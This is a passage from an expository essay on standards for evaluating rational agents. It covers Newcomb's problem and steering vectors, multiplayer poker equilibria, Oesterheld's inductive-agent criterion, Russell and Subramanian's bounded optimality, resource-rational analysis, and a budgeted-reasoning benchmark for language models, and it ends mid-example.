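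*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats one-boxing as an attitude. It studies steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. One of the behaviours is a tendency to one-box, and answers are classed by whether they match it, with no claim that they are correct. The instructions are less neutral, because they tell the model to one-box as someone who trusts predictive systems and cares about long-term outcomes, or to two-box as someone who is sceptical of predictors and prefers immediate rewards. Yet the causal argument for two-boxing grants that the predictor is accurate, and neither choice involves waiting. Answers given under these instructions may therefore reflect trust and patience more than causal and evidential reasoning.

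### Poker with six players

Other agents can also leave an ideal undefined, even if none of them can predict anything. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with a probability of one third. An equilibrium strategy is a good ideal in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses. If the rules favour neither side, a player who uses it will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. An evaluator can score any strategy by how much the most damaging opponent would win against it.

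This guarantee does not hold with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If the ring is marked like a clock face, one of three players might compute the equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and take 12, while another computes the one at 1, 5 and 9 and takes 1. Each has played its part in an equilibrium, but they end up next to each other. No player can calculate which equilibrium the others have in mind.

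Brown and Sandholm faced this problem when they built Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. They decided to aim for consistently beating elite human players rather than satisfying any definition from game theory. Pluribus started from random play, learned by playing against copies of itself, and then searched for better moves during the game. It did not adapt to its opponents' habits. In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of thirteen who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average per hand of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet used as a unit for winnings), with a standard error of 25 thousandths. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, and the program won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard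 error of 15 thousandths.

The reference score here is zero, which means breaking even against these particular professionals. Pluribus's main result was 48, which Brown and Sandholm call a very high win rate for this kind of poker. Even after a statistical correction that removed much of the luck, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The second experiment also suggests that the advantage is real. But beating these professionals does not show how much more a better strategy would have won from them, or how Pluribus would do at a table of other programs.

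Equilibrium strategies can still work well with more than two players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) describes an agent that follows an exact equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, a miniature form of poker, and did well, as its title indicates. But such a strategy has no guarantee that holds whatever the other players do, so here too the evaluator has to test the agent in actual play.

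### Choices with no best option

An ideal also requires that some option be at least as good as all the others. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock asked when to drink a bottle of wine that keeps improving forever, a puzzle retold in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). No option is best, because drinking it a day later would always be better, and never drinking it is worst of all.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version in which the agent makes one decision after another. A man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. Since a day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, he accepts. As he leaves Hell, he gets the same offer again, with the new days in Heaven added to those he is already owed. After n acceptances he has spent n days in Hell and is owed 2n days in Heaven, a net gain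 of n days. Accepting once more therefore always improves his position, but if he always accepts, he spends eternity in Hell.

Philosophers disagree about whether the man has made a mistake. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that a disaster does not count against a decision rule if it befalls only agents who cannot bind themselves to a plan. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines what this defence would imply for other debates and argues that we should reject it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares such cases to having circular preferences, since a bookmaker could drain money from these agents although nothing is obviously wrong with what they want.

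How to score an agent depends on whether the values have an upper bound. If the wine is worth 1 − 1/n on day n, no day is best, but the value approaches 1, so someone who drinks on day 100 gets 99% of a limit that nobody can exceed. If the wine is worth n on day n, there is no limit to compare with. A benchmark designer can create one by stopping the test after a set number of rounds, but the score then depends on where the test stops. Accepting ten offers achieves the maximum in a test of ten rounds, but only 1% of the maximum in a test of a thousand. Simon's satisficing avoids this problem because an agent that takes the first option to reach its aspiration level doesn't need to know whether a better one exists. The evaluator still has to decide what aspiration level is high enough.

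Sometimes even a single option has no finite expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among the main challenges to expected utility theory. An example from Arntzenius and colleagues involves two lottery tickets, A and B, whose prizes are powers of two with no upper limit and whose expected values are both infinite. Whatever either ticket turns out to be worth, the other is worth at least a seventh more on average. An agent that compares the tickets this way will pay a cent to swap A for B and another cent to swap back, ending with its original ticket and two cents less. Capping the prizes removes the paradox, so it will rarely affect real benchmarks, whose scores are bounded.

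### A criterion that asks for learning instead of optimality

Oesterheld and colleagues developed a definition of rationality for agents that cannot compute everything and may face predictions of their own behaviour. It requires an agent to learn from its results over a long series of decisions, but doesn't require any single choice to be the best one.

In each round t, the agent sees a finite list of options, chooses one, and states an estimate eₜ, between 0 and 1, of the reward it will get. It then receives the actual reward rₜ, also between 0 and 1. The theory defines no rewards for options the agent did not take.

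The agent's choices are judged against a set of hypotheses. A hypothesis is a rule that, in every round, recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ for taking it. The set might contain, for example, all rules that a program can compute within a given time. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* with respect to this set if it meets two requirements.

**No overestimation.** As T grows, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must not stay above zero by any fixed amount. The agent may be too optimistic for a while, but in the long run its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.

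**Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where hₜ is greater than eₜ. It may do this a finite number of times without testing the hypothesis. To reject it infinitely often, the agent must test it by taking the option it recommends, and the tests must keep showing that it promises too much. Specifically, the hypothesis's record, which is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the test rounds so far, must tend to minus infinity across the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

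Both requirements are necessary. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, but it cannot cover a hypothesis that promises 0.5 and achieves it. An agent that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis, because none can promise more than 1, but it overestimates unless its rewards average 1.

### Betting on digits of pi

Suppose an agent can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. By the ideal standard, the agent should calculate the digit and take it if it is 1. This advice is useless to any real agent because the calculation is out of reach, and most people would say that an agent that has no idea what the digit is should take the 0.6.

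Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a series of rounds. In round t, the agent chooses between a guaranteed payment xₜ and the 2ᵗ-th digit of pi, which is past the quintillionth digit by round 60. They then introduce hypotheses one at a time.

1. One hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and promises exactly xₜ. It always keeps its promise, so its record stays at 0 and never falls. The agent can therefore reject it only a finite number of times, and from some round onwards every estimate is at least xₜ.
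2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than a half, say 0.49. If the agent has no way to predict the digits, the test rounds pay 0.5 on average and the record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent can't go on rejecting this hypothesis either, so its estimates eventually stay at 0.49 or above. The same holds for 0.499 and for every other promise below a half.
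3. In the long run, then, the estimates are at least as large as the greater of xₜ and 0.5. Because the agent may not overestimate, its average reward has to be that large too. Without a way to predict the digits, it can achieve this only by taking the digit when xₜ is below a half and the certain payment when xₜ is above a half, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Suppose xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. An agent that always takes the certain payment averages 0.45, and one that always takes the digit averages 0.5. The criterion requires an average of 0.55. If half of the digits are ones, a being that knew every digit would average 0.725, but the criterion does not penalise the agent for falling short of that.

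The conclusion depends on the agent being unable to predict the digits. They look random in every statistical sense, but nobody has proved that no quick method can guess them better than chance. If someone found such a method and it ran fast enough to belong to the set of hypotheses, the agent would have to learn to use it.

### The adversarial offer again

Suppose an agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer in every round, and one hypothesis always recommends a₀ and promises a reward of 0.5. Because a₀ yields exactly 0.5, the hypothesis keeps its promise. The agent can therefore reject it only a finite number of times, so the agent's estimates are eventually at least 0.5. To avoid overestimating, the agent must also average a reward of at least 0.5. Since a₁ yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take a₀ in all but a vanishing share of rounds. No contradiction arises, because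 the criterion does not depend on what a₁ would have yielded in rounds when the agent didn't take it.

The agent must still try a₁ now and then to test a hypothesis that recommends a₁ and promises a reward of 1, because that promise exceeds the agent's own estimate in every round. If it runs these tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then after 1,000 rounds it has made ten tests and the hypothesis has a record of −10, which justifies the rejections so far. The tests have lowered the agent's average reward from 0.5 to 0.495, and this loss shrinks towards zero as the tests become rarer.

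### What the criterion guarantees and what it leaves open

Oesterheld and colleagues describe how to build an agent of this kind, which holds an auction among its hypotheses in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, uses the bid as its estimate, subtracts the bid from the winner's account and adds the reward received. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money. Each account also receives small allowances, which are large enough in total that every hypothesis can eventually be tested again, but small enough per round not to cause lasting overestimation. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Some extra time is unavoidable except in trivial cases, because no agent can meet the criterion for all the hypotheses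 computable within a time limit while keeping to the same limit itself.

The main guarantee applies when a fast program can identify, in every round, an option and a minimum reward that the option is certain to give. The agent's long-run average reward will then be at least the average of those minimums. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards look random to the agent, as the digits of pi do.

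The guarantee for safe options also leads these agents to one-box in Newcomb's problem, so the criterion favors one side of the dispute over that problem. A causal decision theorist could object that it trains agents to make the wrong choice because it is based only on the rewards they received, not on what they would have received from the other choice. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately leave out the untaken options because including them produced the contradiction in the adversarial offer.

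The criterion also does not pick an equilibrium. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets nothing. Each player can secure 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that two agents that meet the criterion can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both of them more than they could secure alone, so here they may cooperate almost always or almost never. The criterion therefore permits cooperation, which many theories of learning in games rule out, but an evaluator could not use it to decide which outcome the players should have reached. In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the criterion guarantees a player only the payoff for losing, because any fixed move can lose.

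The verdict also depends on the set of hypotheses. Suppose option A pays 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even ones, and option B does the reverse. If each hypothesis in the set recommends the same option and promises the same reward in every round, an agent that averages 0.5 can pass. If the set also includes a hypothesis that recommends A in odd rounds and B in even ones, and promises 1 each time, the agent has to average 1. Choosing the set of hypotheses is therefore part of choosing the standard, as choosing the weights was for Legg-Hutter intelligence.

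The most serious limit for benchmarks is that the criterion constrains only the long run. An agent could take a₁ in each of its first million rounds, earn nothing, then learn to choose better and still meet the criterion. No finite test can show whether an agent meets it, and it doesn't classify any single decision as right or wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory can specify the best use of a given amount of computing for every problem, and that a standard for what agents learn is therefore the most one can ask for at this level of generality.

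An evaluator can still compute the two quantities in the definition over a finite run without knowing the best possible score. If an agent's estimates average 0.8 over 1,000 rounds while its rewards average 0.5, it has overestimated by an average of 0.3 per round. Similarly, if a simple rule with a predicted reward of 0.7 delivered that reward in all fifty rounds when the agent followed it, an agent that still estimates 0.5 and usually chooses something else is ignoring good evidence.

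## Resource rationality, or the best use of limited computation

Resource rationality can measure how well an agent did on a test of two hundred tasks, unlike a criterion that applies only in the long run. It keeps expected utility as the measure of success, but compares the agent only with other ways of using the same machine. To use it, the evaluator needs to describe the agent's machine as well as its environment.

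### Four notions of rationality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares four properties that a designer might want an agent to have. Chess with a time limit illustrates the differences.

- **Perfect rationality.** At every moment the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. It always plays the best move, and always in time.
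- **Calculative rationality.** The agent eventually arrives at the action that was best when it began to think. A program that searches every line of play to the end has this property, but may need 10⁵⁰ times as long as it has.
- **Metalevel rationality.** The agent chooses its computations as well as its actions. For each move, it finds the combination of calculation and action that gives the best result.
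- **Bounded optimality.** The agent runs whichever program performs best on its machine, averaged over the situations it will meet.

Outside trivial environments, no program is perfectly rational, because choosing an action takes time and the environment can change in the meantime. Calculative rationality is achievable, but it is of little use if the answer comes too late. The problem with metalevel rationality is less obvious, because choosing computations well seems to be what an agent with little time needs.

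### What a computation is worth

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard of this kind, which he called type II rationality: maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". It depends on the value of computation, which is the expected gain in decision quality from a further computation, minus its cost. For a computation c,

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ EU(a | result of c)] − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(c)

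The first term is the expected utility of choosing after seeing the result, averaged over the possible results. The second is the expected utility of choosing now.

For example, the delivery agent can take six minutes to read its traffic camera pictures and find out whether there is a jam. The chance of a jam varies from day to day, and the agent knows that chance each morning.

| Chance of a jam | Best average without the pictures | Average if reading took no time | Gain | Value of computation |
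|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 min | 21.2 min | 2.8 min | −3.2 min |
| 20% | 28 min | 22.4 min | 5.6 min | −0.4 min |
| 30% | 32 min | 23.6 min | 8.4 min | +2.4 min |
| 40% | 32 min | 24.8 min | 7.2 min | +1.2 min |
| 60% | 32 min | 27.2 min | 4.8 min | −1.2 min |

Reading the pictures helps only on mornings when it changes the agent's choice. Without them, the agent would take the ring road when a jam is unlikely and the town streets when one is likely, and it would usually be right. The pictures are worth the wait only if the chance of a jam is between about 21% and 50%.

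The gain is never negative, whatever the chance of a jam. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* calls it Bayesian lore that nobody should turn down free information, because at worst it leaves the decision unchanged. On this view, the information in apparent exceptions only seems free, as in this example, where it takes six minutes.

The psychologist Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, calls the choice of computations by this kind of reckoning rational metareasoning. The agent picks the computation c that maximises

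maxₐ E[u(x)] − cost(c)

where x is the outcome of action a and the agent takes the expectation using the probabilities that c gave it. As Griffiths points out, ordinary expected utility theory concerns only actions in the outside world, while this version also covers what goes on inside the agent before it acts.

But working out the value of a computation also takes computation. Suppose it takes the delivery agent one minute. On a morning with a 20% chance of a jam, the agent spends the minute, learns that the pictures aren't worth reading, and averages 29 minutes instead of the 28 it would have averaged without the calculation. Working out beforehand whether the calculation was worthwhile would take time as well, and so would deciding whether to do that.

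Good applied type II rationality to chess programs, which look ahead by examining one position after another. Russell and Subramanian explain that if each move has a time limit, a type II rational program examines whichever sequence of positions leads it to the best move in time. But choosing the right computation is often harder than solving the original problem. To identify the right sequence of positions, the program would more or less need to have found the best move already.

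### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian get out of the regress by changing what they optimise. Let M be a machine and L the set of programs it can run, which is finite because the machine's memory is finite. Let E be an environment that the agent may face, with probability p(E), and let V(l, M, E) be the utility of everything that happens there when program l runs on M. A bounded-optimal program is then

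l* = arg max Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E)

where the maximum is over all programs l in L and the sum is over all environments E. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the agent need not contain any representation of it.

V already includes the cost of thinking, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that thinks too long, for example, loses on time. Deliberation about deliberation is also part of the program and takes time from the same run. When the chance of a jam is 20%, a delivery program that spends a minute estimating the value of computation averages 29 minutes, and one that drives off at once averages 28. The designer can compare these two averages without considering any further level of deliberation.

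This doesn't rule out metareasoning. If the chance of a jam varies, a good program may include the rule "read the pictures when the chance is between 21% and 50%", which takes almost no time to apply. The agent benefits from the calculation behind the rule without redoing that calculation every morning.

Some program always meets this standard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best average result under tournament conditions. A bounded-optimal program exists even for deciding when to open the wine that improves forever, because among the finitely many programs that eventually open the bottle, one waits longest. The definition still depends on the probabilities p(E), so it doesn't help an evaluator who has no good way to choose them.

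### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian give the example of an agent with three procedures for making the same decision. Each procedure takes a certain time to run and then recommends an action. The procedure's quality is the expected reward of that action.

| Procedure | Quality | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 s |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 s |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 s |

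If the agent must act exactly ten seconds from now, it should run the slow procedure and collect 0.7. With a fixed deadline, the best program is always the single best procedure that finishes in time, so with a six-second deadline the agent should run the medium one.

The problem changes if each second carries a fixed penalty, because the agent then wants the highest quality after subtracting the total penalty. In this example, each procedure's quality is a tenth of its running time in seconds, so the slow one is best if the penalty is below 0.1 per second, and none is worth running if it is higher.

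Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. When it comes, the agent gets a signal and acts on the best recommendation it has so far. If it has none, it earns nothing.

| Program | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
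| Quick, then slow | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

The slow procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so the agent does better with the medium one. Running the quick procedure before the medium one is equally good on average, because the agent more often has an answer ready but waits two seconds longer for the better one. Adding the slow procedure at the end changes nothing, because it could not finish within ten seconds. If the deadline could come at any time up to 20 seconds, though, the slow procedure would score 0.455 and the medium one 0.375.

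An agent that runs the slow procedure under the ten-second version therefore scores 0.21/0.25, or 84% of the best score possible on its machine. An infinitely fast machine would earn 0.7 from the same procedures. If the evaluator used 0.7 as the reference score, the agent would score 30%, and the best program for its machine would score only 36%.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads postcodes and has to finish with each letter before the next arrives. It could choose from forty neural networks, with the slower ones more accurate. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. The figures depend on the assumed curve linking time to accuracy, but they show how much better scheduling alone can improve performance.

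### Close enough on a faster machine

Finding the very best program is rarely possible, and Russell and Subramanian expected the strict standard to be too demanding for most interesting agents. They therefore defined a looser one, modelled on the way computer scientists ignore constant factors when they compare running times. Let V*(l, M, n) be the worst result that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n above n₀,

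V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

where kM is the same machine made k times faster. In other words, the program would match any rival in the worst case, once environments are complex enough, if it had a machine k times as fast. A second version uses average results instead of worst ones.

The looser standard makes it possible to build one program for many kinds of deadline. This program runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. With the three procedures above, the one-second program does nothing, the two- and four-second programs each run the quick procedure, and the eight-second program runs the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, the agent has the quick procedure's answer after half a second and the slow procedure's after 2.75 seconds. The best program on the original machine runs the quick procedure and then the medium one,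 and has their answers after two and seven seconds. The doubling program therefore does at least as well whenever the deadline falls, even though its designer didn't know the deadline.

A fourfold speedup is enough in general, because rounding a deadline up to the next power of two at most doubles the time, and repeating all the shorter runs at most doubles it again.

This standard is lenient for a benchmark. An agent that wastes three quarters of its computing time can meet it, and the definition allows k to be as large as a million. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that meets the standard unless k were enormous, but an evaluator with a particular machine and budget would want to know k.

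### From machines to people

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to the human brain. Their most general equation picks out, from all the minds that a given brain could have, the one with the highest expected utility over a whole life. If life divides into separate episodes, this leads to a formula for the best way to make a single decision:

h* = arg max { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] }

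The maximum is over all the heuristics h that the brain can carry out. Here t is the time the heuristic takes, ρ the mental resources it ties up, and λ the value of what the person could otherwise have done with them. People rarely know their environment exactly, so another version averages the whole expression over the environments that fit what they have learned or inherited. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have done most of this optimization, so people don't have to solve the equations themselves.

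The equations are the core of a research method, resource-rational analysis, which has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Make an assumption about which algorithms the mind could use, what their resources cost, and how much accuracy is worth.
3. Find the algorithm with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
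5. Revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop once the predictions are accurate enough or the assumptions realistic enough.

Anchoring is a well-known case. People estimating an unknown number tend to start from some initial figure and don't adjust it enough. Psychologists traditionally took this as a sign that people think too little.

A toy example shows how stopping early can be right. Suppose someone's first guess is 32 units too low, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. The person loses one point for each unit of error, and each adjustment takes effort worth three points.

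| Adjustments | Remaining error | Effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

The best policy is to make three adjustments and accept an answer that is 4 units too low. In the model that Lieder and Griffiths describe, the adjustments are random proposals. The mind accepts or rejects them by a rule that would eventually bring its estimates to the ideal answer. They report that many anchoring biases are consistent with people stopping at the best point. This doesn't show that people do stop there, because other explanations may fit the same answers.

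Other studies score people against this standard. In planning experiments, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent, but agreed with the bounded-optimal strategy on only about 55% of their planning steps. Scoring them by matching steps would therefore have made their performance look much worse. When judging noisy images, such as whether more dots were moving left or right, people gathered too much information before deciding.

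### Does "ought implies can" justify the standard?

So far resource rationality is a way to rank programs. Calling an agent irrational for falling short of it takes an argument, and a natural one starts from the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible:

1. An agent ought to meet a standard only if it can.
2. An agent with limited computation usually can't meet the ideal standard.
3. It can run the best program that its machine is able to run.
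4. Among the things it can do, it ought to do whatever has the highest expected utility.

It would follow that the agent ought to be bounded-optimal and has no duty to be ideal.

The principle in step 1 is plausible for blame, since nobody would blame a chess player for missing a win that takes a supercomputer a month to find. But an ideal the agent cannot reach can still serve as a reference score, as tables of perfect chess play do. The principle therefore affects only what we can conclude about the agent from a low score.

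Step 2 holds for chess and for planning large delivery rounds, but not for choosing between two roads with known probabilities of a traffic jam, where limited computation would not excuse a wrong choice.

The third step can go wrong because, for any single problem, there is a program that already contains the right answer and prints it at once. If a benchmark consists of 200 fixed maps, the bounded-optimal program stores the shortest tour for each, provided they all fit in memory. The bounded standard is then the same as the ideal one. The two differ only when the evaluator averages over far more maps than the machine could store, which is a reason to generate new test problems instead of reusing a published list.

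The machine can run the best program, but an agent already running a different program may have no way to find the better one or switch to it. Russell and Subramanian observe that designers control programs, so if the argument puts anyone under an obligation, it is the designer. This matters for people, who did not design their own brains, but less for an AI benchmark, which is usually used to judge the system a developer has built.

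The argument depends mostly on step 4, which "ought implies can" does not support. That principle rules out the unreachable ideal but doesn't select among the many reachable standards that remain. An agent can take the first option that is good enough, follow a simple rule that suits its environment, or choose whatever limits the damage in the worst case. Resource rationality selects by expected utility, so it needs the same defence as expected utility itself.

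### Which limits count as fixed?

George Miller estimated in 1956 that a person's short-term memory holds about seven items, give or take two, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* recounts. One could treat that limit as fixed and look for the best strategy with seven slots. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, object that training and mnemonic tricks can largely overcome ordinary memory limits. They also point out that the standard becomes empty if the brain's whole structure is treated as fixed, because the brain could then have done nothing else, and whatever it did counts as optimal.

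The same choice came up with the traffic cameras, which the agent was right to ignore only if it was running on a slow machine. Evaluating an AI agent involves many such choices, including whether to hold fixed the underlying language model, its instructions, its tools and the number of tokens it may use.

Lieder and Griffiths treat people's cognitive limits as something one can assess separately from how well people work within them. Even if people make the best use of the brains they have, one can still ask whether evolution should have given them better ones. Lieder and Griffiths also warn that a strategy designed for someone who can remember seven items might be disastrous for someone who can remember four.

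Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs raise a related worry that each study picks its own kind of limit, such as time, memory or attention. They would instead express every limit as a capacity to carry information. Lieder and Griffiths reply that some limits concern how much computing a mind can do with the information it holds, and that a shortage of time differs from a small memory.

The decision that a benchmark result will inform should determine the benchmark's list of limits, because no theory will supply one. Someone choosing between two finished products should hold the products and their price fixed. A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger token budget should vary the budget and compare the best performance at each level.

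### Costs that can excuse any behaviour

In the anchoring example, the person who stopped after three adjustments was optimal because each adjustment cost three points. Someone who stopped after one, with an error of 16, would also have been optimal if each adjustment had cost between 8 and 16 points. Every stopping point is optimal for some cost, so a researcher who infers the cost from the behaviour can never find anybody irrational.

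The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev makes roughly this objection to resource-rational analysis: with enough freedom to choose the limits and costs, a researcher can usually find a combination that makes behaviour look nearly rational, so the fit is no evidence that people are rational. In *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) concede the point and say that their method assumes bounded optimality to search for likely mental processes. They add that its successes show that the assumption is useful, not that it is true.

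They do offer safeguards. Ideally, researchers measure the limits independently, for example with separate tests of memory or processing speed. When they can't, they should judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it wasn't built to explain. In the toy example, a researcher could infer a cost of three points from the first experiment and then double the penalty for errors. The model would then predict four adjustments, so if people still made three, something in the model would be wrong.

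Lieder and Griffiths describe one such success, in which a computer program searched for the resource-rational way to choose between gambles when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the rest. The program found a previously undescribed heuristic, which is to look only at what each gamble pays under the most likely outcome and take the first that pays enough. A later experiment found that people use this heuristic, specifically on problems of this type.

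Evaluators of AI agents are in a better position because they can set the token limit and a price for each token and each minute, and publish these numbers before the test. The costs are then part of the task, so nobody has to infer them from the agent's behavior. Evaluators could still use costs to explain away a poor result, but only by adding new ones after the test.

### Where the norm gets its force

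Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts the research method but doubts that it justifies calling people rational or irrational. The usual arguments for maximising expected utility may not carry over to resource-rationality. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, start from coherent preferences. Others show that incoherent beliefs expose an agent to bets it is sure to lose, or that maximising expected utility gives better results in the long run. If the standard rests instead on what helps organisms survive and reproduce, researchers would have to show that resource-rational strategies do help, without simply repeating the same cost-benefit calculation. Colombo also asks how far an agent may fall short of the standard before it has made an error.

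Lieder and Griffiths reply that expected utility theory justifies the norm, because a resource-rational mind gets the most long-run utility that its limits allow. This seems right for the long-run argument. If one program averages a utility of 0.25 per decision and another 0.21, the first will almost certainly have accumulated more after ten thousand independent decisions, whether the programs differ in their preferences or in their speed. But Colombo is right that the arguments from coherence don't transfer automatically. Checking one's preferences for consistency takes computation, and the best program for a slow machine may leave some inconsistencies in place because removing them would lose more utility than it gained.

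A benchmark can avoid much of this dispute. Its designers have chosen a utility function, the score, and they don't have to claim that the agent ought to care about it. They can report that another program on the same machine would have scored higher without deciding whether that makes the agent irrational.

Colombo's question about errors is more of a practical problem. Davis and Marcus mention parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord and people who die taking selfies, and consider it absurd to call such people optimal. Lieder and Griffiths answer that a resource-rational mind is best on average over all the situations it is adapted to, so it will sometimes act on impulse and sometimes think for too long, and isolated blunders don't refute the theory. This is a fair reading of the definition, but it means that no single decision can show that an agent is not resource-rational. The evaluator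 has to compare averages over a stated set of situations.

### When the best program is itself unknown

Resource rationality replaces an ideal that the agent can't compute with an optimum that the evaluator may be unable to compute. Russell and Subramanian joke that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. Lieder and Griffiths say that deciding optimally how to decide is even less tractable than deciding optimally. An evaluator who needs only the ideal answer to each problem can at least hope to find it by working for months. To find the best program, the evaluator has to search a space of programs and run each candidate on many problems.

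The search is manageable if the set of programs is small and simple. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best sequence of networks with different speeds always runs from the least accurate to the most accurate. With forty networks, this leaves 2⁴⁰ sequences, or about a trillion. Their method builds the best sequence from shorter ones in a number of steps proportional to n²L, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. If the forty running times are 1 to 40 seconds, n²L is about 1.3 million.

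The procedures don't have to be known in advance, either. Suppose a learning algorithm produces procedures within 0.02 of the best possible quality for their running times, and estimates each one's quality to within 0.01. Russell and Subramanian's theorem then guarantees that the resulting program is at most 0.04 below the bounded optimum. But the guarantee applies only to agents that run a fixed list of procedures, and such agents are far simpler than a language model that selects its next computation as it runs.

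For more complicated agents, an evaluator can set lower and upper limits on the unknown optimum, as with the shortest tour. The bounded optimum is at least as high as the average score of any program that runs on the same machine within the same budget. A solver with unlimited time gives an upper limit, because no program on the limited machine can beat the ideal. Suppose the agent averages 60 points, the best rival on the same budget averages 75, and the ideal is 80. The agent then achieves between 75% and 80% of what its machine allows. If the ideal were 200, the range would be 30% to 80%, which is too wide to show much more than that a better program exists.

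## Tests of how language models spend a limited budget

The range for an unknown bounded optimum is often too wide to be useful. An evaluator can get a narrower answer by asking only how well the model would have done if it had divided its budget better but otherwise worked just as it does on one problem at a time. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), whose name stands for resource-rational reasoning, is built around that question.

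### Six problems on one budget

Each test is a contest of six problems that share a single budget. The problems come from olympiad mathematics, competitive programming or abstract reasoning (puzzles that a program generates and checks), with 50 contests in each subject. Every contest has three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one. A problem counts as hard if three reference models wrote long answers to it without a limit. The model under test receives the problems, the budget and an instruction to get as many right as possible, but not the difficulty labels.

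In the tool-free setting, the budget is a number of output tokens. In the agentic setting, the model works in a command-line shell, and the budget is a number of actions that compute something, such as running a script or compiling a program. Reading a file or writing down an answer does not count toward the budget.

Models differ greatly in how much they write, so Wang and colleagues base each model's budget on the average number of tokens it uses per contest when working without a limit. The budget is 20% of that average (strong pressure) or 80% (moderate pressure). In tool-free mathematics at 20%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 19,161 tokens for six problems and Claude Opus 4.8 gets 472. The results therefore compare each model with itself and don't measure which model gets more out of a token. A model that pads its answers when working without a limit also gets a looser budget.

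### A reference score from the model's own record

Wang and colleagues also give the model each problem on its own, at five spending levels: 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80% of what it naturally uses on a whole contest. Five runs at each level give a success rate, and the five rates make up the problem's response curve. An oracle, meaning a calculation that has all the curves in front of it, then chooses a level for each problem so as to

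maximise Σ qₚ(ℓₚ) subject to Σ b(ℓₚ) ≤ B

Here ℓₚ is the level chosen for problem p, qₚ(ℓₚ) is the model's success rate on p at that level, b(ℓₚ) is the amount of budget the level uses, and B is the contest budget. Skipping a problem uses no budget and adds nothing to the score. This is a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable load a bag can hold. Six problems with six options each allow only 46,656 combinations, so a computer can try them all.

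A case with two problems and a budget of 10 shows how this works.

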